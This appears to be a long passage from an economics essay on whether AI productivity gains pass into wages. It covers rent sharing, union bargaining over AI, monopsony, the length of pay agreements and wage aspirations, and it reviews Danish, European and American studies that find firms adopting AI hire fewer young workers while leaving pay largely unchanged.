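Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that this has happened on a large scale. Firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs with high rents, because those jobs are the most expensive to staff. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate that the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives. At that rate, a worker earning 50,000 euros would have an alternative worth about 37,000. Replacing that worker with software that costs between those two amounts would be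 profitable for the firm but wasteful for the economy.

Acemoglu and Restrepo find two kinds of evidence that automation reduced workers' rents. Within groups of similar workers, it lowered wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect high-rent jobs. Exposed groups also moved out of industries and occupations that pay comparable workers more, and out of jobs that people rarely quit. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about a fifth of the relative wage decline of exposed groups to lost rents. They also estimate that the waste from automating high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gain, leaving an increase of 0.3 to 1.3 percent over 36 years.

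These figures depend on the assumption that rents do not adjust when automation becomes possible. As Acemoglu and Restrepo point out, the waste disappears if workers and firms bargain efficiently over jobs as well as pay. Leduc and Liu assume that wages do adjust. Real firms probably do some of both, so a worker can lose rent through a smaller pay rise or by losing the job.

A survey of wage expectations captures the smaller pay rise but not the pay lost by workers who are let go. An owner who plans to keep eight clerks at 50,000 euros each and let two others go will report flat pay. The two who leave may take jobs at 48,000 euros or less with employers whose forecasts do not include them.

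### Does sharing the gain discourage investment?

Employers sometimes argue that there will be fewer gains if workers expect a share of every one. Paul Grout set out this argument formally in 1984, and economists call it the hold-up problem. A firm buys new equipment first, and by the time it negotiates wages it can no longer get its money back. The workers then bargain over the whole gain, although the firm paid the full cost.

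Suppose AI would add 2,000 euros per worker and cost 1,900, all paid in advance. The project is worth doing because it adds 100 euros on balance. But with s at 1/11, workers get 182 euros of the gain. The firm keeps 1,818, which is 82 less than it spent. A firm that foresees this loss does not invest, so neither it nor its workers gain.

How much this matters depends on the workers' share. If they get 1/11 of the gain, the firm gives up only projects that cost more than about 91 percent of the gain. If they took 29 cents of each euro, as in the patent study, the firm would give up any project that cost more than 71 percent. For AI the problem is usually smaller, because most firms rent it by subscription. If the firm can cancel, the 1,900 euros is part of k when the two sides negotiate. They divide the remaining 100 euros, of which the firm gets 91, and the project goes ahead. The firm cannot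 recover the cost of training staff and preparing data in this way.

The argument also applies only to software that helps workers who stay. A firm that replaces a worker does not have to share the gain with that worker, and Acemoglu and Restrepo show that rents in wages encourage too much automation of this kind. Expected sharing may therefore shift investment from software that assists workers to software that replaces them, without reducing total investment.

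Workers can also face a hold-up problem. They put effort into learning new tools, and they know better than the owner which parts of their job the software does well. If they expect the owner to keep the whole gain, or to use what they reveal to cut their jobs, they have little reason to help.

The usual remedy is to agree on the division before anyone invests, for example through a profit-sharing scheme. If the owner promises staff a tenth of any profit above 20,000 euros per worker, after the cost of AI, the owner still gains from every project that pays for itself. A successful 2 percent gain brings each worker 200 euros, and a failed project adds nothing to the owner's wage bill. This would suit employers who do not want to budget a pay rise for a gain that may not come. Because the bonus depends on profit, workers also keep it if the software makes them easier to replace, at least until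 the scheme comes up for renewal.

Staff have to be able to trust the accounts, which is easier in a large company than in a nine-person practice whose owner also draws a salary from the profit. Brüll and colleagues cite Franceschelli and co-authors (2010), who found that productivity gains raised pay more directly under performance pay than under fixed wages, even though productivity rose by similar amounts under both systems.

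### Unions and works councils

A union can change d, the earnings the firm keeps if bargaining fails, as well as the share s. If one of the ten workers leaves, the others can cover some of the work. Suppose this lets the firm keep 5,500 euros of its earnings from the job. A worker who negotiates alone then bargains over a rent of 16,500 euros and gets a wage of 49,500. If all ten negotiate together and threaten to stop work, nobody can cover the work, so d is 0 again and the wage is 50,000. AI weakens this advantage if software can keep the firm running during a strike.

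How closely wages follow a firm's gain also depends on the level at which a union bargains. In Germany, as Byambasuren describes it, unions and employers' associations mostly negotiate pay for a whole industry and region, and each firm then decides how many people to employ. Such an agreement can follow a gain that most firms in the industry share, but it cannot closely follow a gain at one firm. Industry agreements covered 59 percent of employment in 2000 and 43 percent in 2020, and another 8 percent came under agreements with single firms. Many industry agreements now also contain clauses that let a firm depart from them.

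Works councils, which employees elect at their own workplace, have a say in day-to-day management but do not normally negotiate pay scales, so they affect pay indirectly. A council that persuades the owner to train clerks on new software, and not to let it take over their work, keeps d low and may raise y. The gain can then reach the clerks only through the industry agreement or individual raises.

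Unions do not help all workers equally. In Byambasuren's model, workers who do routine tasks bargain separately from other workers, and this explains why the threat of automation hurts one group more than the other. The patent study by Kline and colleagues suggests that without a union, senior staff can win large gains that do not extend to new recruits.

### What workers know

The formula assumes that both sides know all the numbers, but workers often know neither the firm's profit nor what they could earn elsewhere. Brüll and colleagues cite an experiment by Jäger and co-authors (2024), who found that workers base their expectations of outside pay on their current wage. When the researchers told them what others actually earned, the workers changed their plans for job search and bargaining.

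Suppose a worker at the firm with ten workers believes other employers pay 48,000 euros when they pay 49,000. Learning the true figure would raise the bargained wage by 909 euros, five times as much as the 2 percent productivity gain from AI would. A clerk in a shortage occupation who has not looked at job advertisements for some years may be underestimating what other employers pay by much more than 1,000 euros.

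Employees lose less by not knowing their own firm's gain. If s is 1/11, a pay claim based on American employees' expectations of how much AI will add to sales per worker would be only about 120 euros a year lower than one based on executives' expectations.

### Claims over AI in 2026

The unions that raised AI in negotiations in 2026 mostly asked for protection and a say in how employers use it. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that two large unions, OPSEU and CUPE, brought AI clauses into contract talks, and that an arbitration ruling showed how employers were resisting them. In New Zealand, according to the Tertiary Education Union's *TEU Auckland university members claim for AI protections in bargaining* (2026), staff at the University of Auckland wanted agreed principles, a role in designing AI systems, and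 assurance that the systems would not harm jobs. In Britain, Aegis the Union's *AI Starts with Workers* called on financial employers to consult the union.

The bargaining formula provides one reason for these priorities. In the example where AI raises output by 2,000 euros per worker and d by 3,000, a clause that stops the firm from replacing staff with software is worth 273 euros a year to each worker, compared with 182 euros for the worker's share of the higher output. Unions also have more immediate reasons, since a member loses much more by losing a job than by missing a pay rise.

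Employers have often refused to bargain over AI. In *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, Phan Nay (2026) reports that employers in British Columbia made the same argument in talks with unions for dockers, health workers and teachers, saying that AI was too new and was changing too fast. Crystal Braunwarth of the provincial labour federation replied that film workers there had had AI protections in their contracts for years. Her union local represents about 10,000 theatre and film workers, and its agreement defines AI and protects members from some of its effects. The Economic Policy Institute, an American research group, argues in its policy brief *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* that workers need more bargaining power as employers introduce the technology.

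Some unions gain from AI without negotiating over it. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, report that American building unions are already benefiting from data centre construction. Their members' pay depends on demand for electricians and builders, not on a share of the earnings from the software.

A few companies have begun to ask how they should divide the gain. *The AI productivity boom has bosses asking what's in it for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes Amanda Poole, head of personnel at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, who wondered how much of a 20 percent productivity gain the company should keep and how much it should give back. She said the company had not solved the problem. She was thinking of employees' well-being, which may mean time or support instead of money. At the job site Indeed, AI saves employees six hours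 a week, and the company wants to use those hours for innovation.

If a firm gave employees back one of those hours and kept salaries the same, a 40-hour week would become 39 hours and hourly pay would rise by 2.6 percent. The German survey of tax advisers asked about hourly wages, so an adviser with such a plan could have reported it as a rise. In a survey that asked about annual salaries, the same adviser would have reported no change.

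## Hiring, pay dates and other reasons wages move late

The bargaining formula gives the wage the two sides would agree on today, but few firms renegotiate pay whenever their productivity changes. Many raise pay mainly when they need more people, and then only on fixed dates. An owner willing to share a gain may therefore still forecast ordinary pay rises for the next year. Some of these reasons for late raises only postpone a rise, while others permanently reduce it.

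### Paying more in order to grow

A firm that pays less than its rivals loses only some of its staff, whereas in the competitive model it would lose all of them. A clerk who could earn 2 percent more across town has to find the vacancy, apply for it, and perhaps accept a longer commute. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives search and moving costs like these as reasons why people do not quit. Economists call the resulting power over wages monopsony. They measure it by the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, the percentage change in a firm's workforce when it alone changes pay by 1 percent.

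*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) collects 73 studies that estimate the elasticity of labor supply to a firm. The median estimate is 1.9 and the mean is 3.0. The average is about 4 in nine studies that followed firms after demand for their products changed. At an elasticity of 4, a firm that wants 4 percent more staff has to pay about 1 percent more. A firm that plans no extra hiring has no such reason to raise pay.

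At the firm with ten workers, an eleventh would be 10 percent more staff, so pay would have to rise about 2.5 percent, to 51,250 euros. If the owner cannot pay a newcomer more than the others, all ten also get 1,250 euros more. The recruit then costs 51,250 + 12,500 = 63,750 euros, and is worth hiring only if he or she adds more than that. This is why firms with monopsony power pay less than the marginal product of labour. If nothing else constrains the firm, the wage that maximises its profit is

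wage = marginal product × e / (1 + e)

where e is the elasticity. With e at 4, the wage is 80 percent of the marginal product, so a wage of 50,000 euros implies a marginal product of 62,500.

Suppose AI raises that marginal product by 2 percent, and each 1 percent of extra staff lowers it by half a percent because the best clients come first. If pay rises by x percent, staff grow by 4x percent and the marginal product rises by 2 − 2x percent. Pay has to rise by the same percentage as the marginal product, so x = 2 − 2x. The firm therefore pays about 0.67 percent more and employs about 2.7 percent more people. If it cannot find more clients, neither the marginal product nor pay rises.

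Firms can also grow by means other than higher pay. Studies that start from a change in pay put the elasticity at about 2 on average, so a firm should need to raise pay by 2 percent to get 4 percent more staff. Yet the firms in the demand studies raised pay by only about half as much. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that employers may also recruit harder or improve working conditions, neither of which would appear in a wage forecast. In one study they cite, the elasticity is between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run, so a firm that wants to grow quickly has to raise pay much more than one that grows slowly.

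### Hiring plans in the surveys

If firms raise pay mainly to grow, wage forecasts should stay flat when productivity expectations rise and hiring plans do not. Yotzov and colleagues found that between early 2025 and the following winter, British executives raised their forecast of AI's effect on productivity over three years from 1.5 to 1.9 percent, but lowered their forecast of its effect on jobs from −0.8 to −1.4 percent. The implied gain in output shrank from about 0.7 to 0.5 percent. If the elasticity of staffing to relative pay is 4, a firm that wants 1.4 percent fewer staff can let its pay fall about 0.35 percent behind its competitors' and wait for people to leave.

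Executives who expected their firms to grow also expected larger productivity gains from AI. Those firms have the strongest reason to raise pay, but they might have done so without AI.

The tax advisers who received the automation scores did not clearly change their hiring plans, but they did plan an extra 0.3 points of pay. These results are compatible. Caldwell and colleagues describe a study of a large employer that London's living-wage rules forced to pay more, while almost none of its competitors had to. For each 1 percent of extra pay, it gained about 3 percent more recruits and had 1.6 percent fewer departures. At that rate, 0.3 percent more pay would bring 0.9 percent more recruits. The control group planned to hire the equivalent of 13.58 percent of its staff over three years, so the increase would take that to 13.7 percent, a difference too small for the survey to detect. The lack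 of a clear change in hiring plans is therefore evidence against a large expansion and the large pay rise that would go with it, but it is consistent with a small expansion and a small pay rise.

### Pay dates

Many firms review pay once a year. If productivity gains arrive at random times, the next review is six months away on average. German collective agreements make the wait longer. *Collective Bargaining in Germany 2025* (Schulten 2026) reports that pay agreements signed in 2025 run for 25.4 months on average, and that 12-month agreements cover just over 4 percent of the employees concerned. In 1980 most employees had 12-month agreements, according to *Immer länger?!* (Bispinck 2026), a history of how long agreements run. The average length was 15 months in the 1980s and 1990s and has been 22.7 months since 2000.

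Unions usually want short contract terms so that pay can follow prices and productivity. Employers want long ones because they make costs predictable and prevent strikes for longer. Bispinck thinks terms lengthened because agreeing to a longer term was often the easiest way to reach a compromise.

About 19 million German employees received negotiated rises in 2025, and for 12.7 million of them negotiators had fixed the rise in an earlier year. Collective agreements covered 49 percent of employees in 2024, and another 27 percent worked at firms that said they voluntarily used a sector agreement as a guide. The state sets the dates of rises for the lowest paid. The German minimum wage rose to 13.90 euros an hour in January 2026 and will rise to 14.60 euros in January 2027, regardless of whether an employer adopts AI.

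Suppose the firm with ten workers is six months into a 24-month agreement when AI raises its productivity by 2 percent. The workers would get the rises already in that agreement anyway, so this example ignores them. Suppose also that the next agreement passes on the gain in full after three months without a rise. Most of the 2025 settlements that Schulten lists begin with one to eight of these "zero months".

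| Months since the agreement began | Value added per worker, euros a year | Wage, euros a year | Profit per worker, euros a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 7 to 24 | 102,000 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| 25 to 27 (zero months) | 102,000 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| From 28 | 102,000 | 51,000 | 21,000 |

The workers wait 21 months for higher pay, and each misses out on 1,750 euros. Under ordinary rent sharing, which would have brought each worker 182 euros a year, the loss would be about 320 euros. If a survey asked the owner in month 7 how AI would affect pay over the next 12 months, the correct answer would be that it adds nothing. A question about the next three years would cover 15 months of higher pay.

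German agreements set minimum pay, so the owner may pay more than the agreement requires. But the union may not strike over pay while the agreement runs, which removes the pressure to do so. Negotiators who foresaw the productivity gain could also have scheduled a pay rise for it. In 2020, fast-food chains signed a 54-month agreement that raised pay by 28 percent in stages.

### Costs before cash

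Firms usually have to spend money before a productivity gain brings any in. Staff have to learn the software, someone has to put client records in order, and work slows while people change their routines. Brüll and colleagues found that the tax advisers were more likely to expect new tasks after seeing the automation scores. The share expecting prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI) to become relevant rose by 4.8 percentage points, and the share expecting the same of quality assurance rose by 2.8 percentage points. Someone has to do this work, and clients may not pay extra for it.

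Suppose each of the ten workers spends 34 of 1,700 annual hours on training, which costs 2,000 euros of value added per worker, and preparing the data costs another 300 euros per worker. The 2 percent gain is worth 2,000 euros a year per worker but begins after six months, so it adds 1,000 euros in the first year. The firm is 1,300 euros per worker worse off at the end of the first year and breaks even in month 20. Over three years the owner gains 2,700 euros per worker after these costs, or 900 a year, although the owner could correctly tell a survey that AI had raised productivity by 2 percent.

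So far, firms have only small productivity gains from AI to share with workers. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed credited AI with an average productivity gain of 0.29 percent over the past three years. At the firm with ten workers, that is 290 euros a year per worker, compared with the 1,400 euros implied by the executives' forecast for the next three years.

### Waiting to be sure

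A pay rise is hard to take back if the productivity gain does not last, but the risk is smaller when pay is rising anyway. Suppose ordinary rises are 3 percent a year, and the owner gives 5 percent because of AI. If the gain fails, a rise of 1 percent the next year puts pay back where it would have been, and the mistake has cost one year of extra pay, about 1,000 euros per worker. If ordinary rises were only 1 percent, undoing the same extra 2 percent would take two years without any rise.

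Staff may still resent a 1 percent raise after a 5 percent raise. In its review of earlier research, *Productivity Growth and the Phillips Curve* (Ball and Moffitt, 2001) cites evidence that people work less hard when they think their pay is unfair, and that firms pay fair wages to protect morale.

Waiting also costs the owner little. Suppose one worker in ten leaves each year, and that replacing someone costs a year's pay, as Kline and colleagues estimated for firms with patents. If departures responded to pay as they did in the London study, 2 percent more pay would reduce them by 3.2 percent, from 10 in every 100 workers to 9.68. That would save the owner 160 euros per worker a year, against 1,000 euros in extra pay. At an American warehouse company, departures were more than five times as sensitive to pay, which would raise the saving to about 870 euros, still less than the extra pay.

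### What workers consider a fair rise

Workers tend to judge a pay rise by the ones they are used to. Ball and Moffitt built this idea into a model of wages and inflation in which employers aim for a real pay rise of

target = constant − γ × unemployment + δ × productivity growth + (1 − δ) × aspiration

The aspiration is the real rise that workers consider fair. It adjusts each year towards what they actually received:

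new aspiration = β × old aspiration + (1 − β) × last year's real pay rise

If δ is 1, a rise in productivity growth immediately raises the target by the same amount, while if δ is 0, only habit matters. Using American data for 1962 to 1995, Ball and Moffitt estimated δ at about 0.4 with price inflation and 0.16 with wage growth. American executives expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by 0.75 points. With these estimates, that would raise the target by only 0.12 to 0.3 points in the first year.

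American productivity growth, adjusted for the business cycle, rose from 1.4 percent a year in 1974–1995 to 2.7 percent in 1996–2000, and unemployment fell to 4.2 percent. Ball and Moffitt used two equations, both estimated on data that ended in 1995, to predict inflation in 2000. The standard equation, which used only unemployment, predicted 8.3 percent. Adding the gap between productivity growth and wage aspirations lowered the prediction to 2.1 percent, much closer to the actual rate of 3.3 percent. A wage equation that assumed productivity growth passed fully into pay overpredicted pay growth by a total of 6.4 percentage points over 1996–2000.

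In this model, workers gain from higher productivity even when their wage aspirations adjust slowly. Firms pass lower labour costs on to customers, so real wages rise through lower inflation rather than larger pay rises. An employer could therefore forecast an ordinary pay rise while real wages in the economy grew quickly.

Ball and Moffitt also found the pattern among individual workers, whose pay rises depended about equally on their own past rises and on those of similar workers. In Chile, productivity growth rose from 0.85 percent a year in 1977–1987 to 4.96 percent in the following decade. Inflation there fell from 26 percent in 1990 to 3 percent in 1997, while unemployment fell too. In a 2002 review, Ball and Mankiw called the link to productivity particularly promising but considered the cause of the American change open to debate. Demographic change and government policy may also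 have contributed.

It is hard to tell from the data how long such a delay lasts. Ball and Moffitt preferred a β of 0.95, which means that aspirations would take more than 13 years to move halfway to a new rate of real pay growth. Their best statistical estimate was 0.52, which implies about one year, and they could not reject either value. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reports that real private-sector pay in the United States fell 0.4 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If workers had been used to real rises of 1 percent, that year would lower their aspiration to 0.93 percent with a β of 0.95 and to 0.33 percent with a β of 0.52.

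### Why a tight labour market may not help

Firms should pass on productivity gains faster when labour is scarce. Workers with more job offers leave more readily, which raises the elasticity of labour supply to each firm. If it rose from 4 to 6 at the firm with ten workers, the wage would go from 80 to 86 percent of the marginal product, or from 50,000 to about 53,600 euros. That increase is more than three times what workers would get if the firm passed on a 2 percent productivity gain in full. In the United States, the median pay rise for people who changed jobs was 16 percent in April 2022, when employers were very short of staff.

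By early 2026 the pay advantage of changing jobs had shrunk. Axios (2026), citing the payroll company ADP, reported pay rises of 6.4 percent for people who changed jobs and 4.5 percent for those who stayed. On an Atlanta Fed measure, the gap was only half a point, 4 percent against 3.5 percent.

Workers can lack good job offers even when unemployment is low. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) puts the job-finding rate of unemployed Americans at 25 percent, down from 30 percent in early 2023, although unemployment stayed relatively low. Unemployment can stay low because few people lose their jobs, even when those who do take longer to find another. A worker in such a market has a secure job but little power to bargain by threatening to leave.

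Vacancies can also be a misleading sign of wage pressure. At the firm with ten workers, each worker costs 50,000 euros and adds 62,500, so the owner would gladly hire another at the current wage. The owner can advertise for years and complain of a shortage without raising pay, because a higher offer would also mean a raise for the other ten. This may partly explain the many vacancies for German tax clerks. Software that does some of the work makes it even easier to leave the post empty.

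### Delays that become permanent

Training bills and agreements end, and an owner eventually learns whether the software works. If the productivity gain has lasted, pay can then rise to the level it would otherwise have reached sooner. The workers in the 24-month case will earn 51,000 euros from month 28, but they will not receive the 1,750 euros they missed unless the union claims it.

Catching up can take much longer than one pay round. When German prices rose 6.9 percent in 2022 and 5.9 percent in 2023, agreed pay fell behind, often because long agreements were still running, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the unions. Agreed pay rose 5.4 percent in 2024, but in 2025 its purchasing power was still almost 3 percent below its 2020 level, by Schulten's figures. A price shock differs from a productivity gain, and this one was far larger than any gain firms expect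 from AI over the next few years, but unions have to win raises for both through the same negotiations.

Competition can also shrink the gain before wages are renegotiated. If competitors buy the same software and cut their prices within the 21 months, the firm may have only 1,000 of the 2,000 euros left by then. The rest goes to its customers, and workers benefit from that part only when they buy something that has become cheaper.

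Bonuses let firms share an uncertain gain quickly, but they do not raise the base for later pay rises. From 2022 to 2024, German employers could pay staff up to 3,000 euros free of tax and social contributions to compensate for inflation. After these payments stopped, agreed pay rose only 2.6 percent in 2025. Schulten calculates that it would have risen 4.2 percent if the end of the payments were excluded. If an owner pays workers who earn 50,000 euros a 1,000 euro AI bonus for two years and then stops, the next negotiation still starts from 50,000 euros.

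Habit could hold real pay back longest if firms kept their savings instead of cutting prices, because workers would get small real rises and come to regard them as normal. In Ball and Moffitt's equations, with δ at 0.4 and unemployment unchanged, real pay growth would take about three years to close half its gap with productivity growth if β is 0.52, and about 34 years if β is 0.95.

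## What has happened to pay where AI and automation were adopted

These delays matter more because most studies that link AI use to payroll records find that firms using AI have not raised pay. Several of the same studies find that these firms hire fewer people, especially young people, so AI may be affecting workers even where pay is flat.

### Danish workers and their chatbots

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where the tax authorities record everyone's earnings, hours and occupation each month. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accountants, office clerks, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to the pay records up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

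The survey asked people how often they used chatbots and how many minutes they saved on days they used them. Someone who used one weekly and saved between 15 and 60 minutes counted as saving 37.5 minutes a week, or 1.6 percent of a 40-hour week. The average user saved 3 percent of working hours. Marketing staff saved 6.1 percent, office clerks 2.2 percent, accountants 1.6 percent and teachers 0.7 percent.

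Saving time with chatbots does not necessarily increase output. Of the users who saved time, 85 percent spent it on other tasks, some of which chatbots had created. Of the new AI-related work that people described, 35 percent was checking what chatbots produced or keeping their use within the rules, and 26 percent was fitting them into existing routines.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools already earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such an employer, and users without encouragement earned about 4 percent more. To find out whether chatbots caused these gaps, Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which measures how a gap changes over time. If users earned 4 percent more than non-users in both November 2022 and December 2024, the method would show no effect of chatbots on pay.

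The pay gaps predated ChatGPT, and the main estimates rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2 percent. Daily users did no better than occasional ones, nor did people who saved more than an hour a day or whose employers provided both a chatbot and training.

Fixed pay scales cannot fully explain why pay did not change, since most workers in these occupations negotiate their pay every year. Central agreements set the pay of nearly all Danish teachers, while software developers bargain locally or individually. The earnings of the two groups responded no differently to chatbots, though estimates for single occupations are much less precise than the average. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some people may accept unchanged pay because a chatbot makes their work easier or more interesting.

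### What 3 to 7 percent means

An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) included an estimate of how much of the gain reached pay. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers how much, if at all, chatbots had changed their earnings, and compared the answers with the time each worker reported saving. Only 3 to 7 percent of the time saved turned into higher earnings, meaning that for each 1 percent of working time saved, pay rose by about 0.03 percent where employers did not encourage chatbots and 0.07 percent where they did.

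Workers guessed both figures in the calculation, and Humlum and Vestergaard warn that the pay records are not precise enough to confirm the result. The result also depends on very few answers. In the newer version, 97.4 percent of the chatbot users whose employers encouraged use reported no effect on their pay, and the average effect was 0.19 percent, so the remaining 2.6 percent must have reported an average of about 7 percent.

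The main text of the 2026 version no longer includes the 3 to 7 percent estimate. It reports average pay effects of 0.05 percent for users whose employers don't encourage chatbot use and 0.19 percent for users whose employers do. Both are still far smaller than the 3 percent time saving, so the result has not reversed. The new version also follows pay for six months longer, and the largest effect it cannot rule out has grown from 1 percent to 2 percent. The range is probably wider because Humlum and Vestergaard now estimate each year separately and compare users only with people who neither use a chatbot nor have an employer who encourages it.

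The size of that range matters because ordinary rent sharing would raise pay very little. The next table shows how much a 3 percent productivity gain would add to the 50,000 euro wage at the firm with ten workers, using the elasticities from the bargaining studies.

| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Rise in pay | Euros a year | Could the 2 percent limit rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
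| Danish workers' own reports | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.09% to 0.21% | 45 to 105 | No |
| Typical firm in the review by Card and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15% to 0.45% | 75 to 225 | No |
| Valuable patents, all workers | 0.35 | 1.05% | 525 | No |
| Gain passed on in full | 1 | 3% | 1,500 | Yes |

The Danish records therefore show that workers did not receive the whole gain, but they cannot show whether employers shared it in the usual proportion or kept all of it.

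A comparison of users with non-users also misses any rise that both groups received. If accountants became worth more and employers raised all their pay by 1 percent to keep them, the gap between accountants who use chatbots and those who don't would stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that no such general rise took place, because 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay and the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of all Danish earnings. Neither argument rules out a small effect. Few people know how their employer decided the size of their rise. And if pay in these occupations had grown 1 percent faster than elsewhere, their share of earnings would have risen only from 20 to about 20.2 percent, which is hard to see in a chart.

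### People who changed occupation

By December 2024, chatbot users had shifted more of their work into new occupations than non-users had, a difference equal to about 4 percent of a full-time job. The users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, partly because they moved into better-paid occupations. They most often moved into IT support and, to some extent, office work, where newcomers can often choose their own tools and need no licence.

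The 12-point gain overstates the effect of chatbots, because Humlum and Vestergaard compared these people with all employed Danes, most of whom stayed where they were, and people who change occupation often do so for better pay. Even if chatbots had caused the whole gain, 4 percent of a job times 12 percent is about half a percent of average earnings, well within the range the study cannot rule out. Still, this is the only place in the Danish data where chatbot use and higher pay appear together, and the workers got the higher pay by changing jobs, not by sharing in their old employer's gain.

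### Firms that hired less and paid the same

In *Prompting Change*, a talk at a Bank of England conference in June, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) of Denmark's central bank compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that did not use it. Adopters are larger and more productive to begin with, so they measured how far each firm departed from its own earlier growth path. If a firm's staff had been growing 5 percent a year and then grows only 2 percent, the firm falls about 3 percent behind that path, even though it has more staff than before.

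In the June results, employment at adopters fell about 8 percent behind over two years, while average hourly pay did not change. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), the working paper that followed in September, estimates the shortfall at 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025, again with no effect on wages. The shortfall came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment ended about 15 percent behind. These firms hired fewer people but did not dismiss more. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 25 percent behind, compared with 7 percent in other occupations, and the decline was sharpest among young graduates.

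When fewer young people join, a flat average wage is harder to interpret, because losing lower-paid staff raises the average even if nobody's pay changes. If two of the ten workers at the example firm earned 40,000 euros and the other eight 52,500, the departure of one junior would raise the average by 2.2 percent. If the average instead stayed at 50,000, the nine who remained would have taken a pay cut of about 2 percent on average. In the Danish data, the missing recruits were often graduates, who tend to earn more than other people their age, and this works in the opposite direction. The two effects may cancel out, or the pay of those who stayed may have risen or fallen slightly without showing up in the average.

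Bonin and colleagues pointed out in their talk that the method also can't detect effects on pay across the whole market. If adopters want fewer young graduates, graduates may have to accept less from every employer. Adopters and other firms would then pay the same lower wage, and comparing them would show no effect. So far there is little sign of this in Denmark. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, took steady total employment as a sign that people who might have joined these firms had found work elsewhere. As long as that remains true, the people still at the adopting firms have options elsewhere that are not much worse than before.

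Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the slower growth. A firm's plans for AI and for its staff may both follow from one strategy, such as operating with fewer people. Subtracting each firm's earlier trend also makes adopters and non-adopters look alike before 2023 almost automatically, so their close match in those years is weak evidence that the two groups are comparable. About half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable, which may explain why their pay did not rise.

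The bank's study and Humlum and Vestergaard's agree on pay but conflict on employment. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out a difference larger than 2 percent in total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots. The bank's study covered a longer period, but that explains only part of the disagreement, because its firms were already 6 percent behind after two years. Both teams used the same pay register but defined adoption differently. The bank used firms' own answers to an official survey and picked out those that started in 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard covered only 11 occupations and used what workers said in late 2024 about their employers' policies, which mixes early and late starters.

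### Productivity and pay in 12,000 firms

Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used survey answers and accounts from more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. They found that AI raised labour productivity at the European firms by 4 percent on average, while employment did not change. Medium-sized and large firms gained most. Workers at firms that used AI also earned higher wages.

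The 4 percent is meant as a causal estimate. To keep firms that were already doing well from distorting the comparison, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption rate in place of the European firm's own choice. This works if American adoption is linked to the European firm's sales per worker only through how useful AI is for that kind of business. It fails if, for example, rising world demand for the industry's products leads American firms to buy AI and also raises sales per worker in Europe.

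The link between AI use and higher pay at European firms is safer to treat as a correlation, because these firms may have paid well before they adopted AI. Better-paying firms adopt AI more readily, and in Denmark, chatbot users already earned more before chatbots were available.

Even if the 4 percent gain is real, it may leave little for pay. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, which means that each worker has more equipment and software, and these cost money. At the firm with ten workers, value added per worker would rise by 4,000 euros. If capital costs per worker rose by 10 percent, from 30,000 to 33,000 euros, only 1,000 euros would be left for the owner and the worker to divide.

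### American occupations

In the United States, researchers mostly lack records of which firms use AI, so they compare occupations instead. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. Pay changed much less than employment. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of more experienced workers stayed stable. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI does the work instead of assisting with it.

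This fits the Danish central bank's finding that firms adjust through hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that the number of young workers fell in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. They think the cause may be the wider economy, or employers who stopped hiring in anticipation of AI.

Two other American studies reach opposite conclusions about pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the asset manager Apollo, found that real pay in the most exposed occupations grew 6.7 percent less after 2023, and that employment did not change. They conclude that firms are collecting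 the gains from AI by holding down wages, and estimate that this costs 5.8 million workers 28 billion dollars a year, or about 4,800 dollars each.

The data behind this result are thin, though if it were right, it would be the clearest evidence yet that employers keep the gain. Edlich and Slok measured exposure by how much people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for an occupation's tasks. They could match only 321 of the roughly 800 occupations in the official statistics, and only 11 of those counted as highly exposed. The loss was 10.7 percent in the bottom quarter of earners and 24.3 percent among service workers, but results for such subgroups must rest on a handful of occupations. A fall of nearly a quarter in two years would be extraordinary for any group of employees who kept their jobs, especially if a chatbot caused it.

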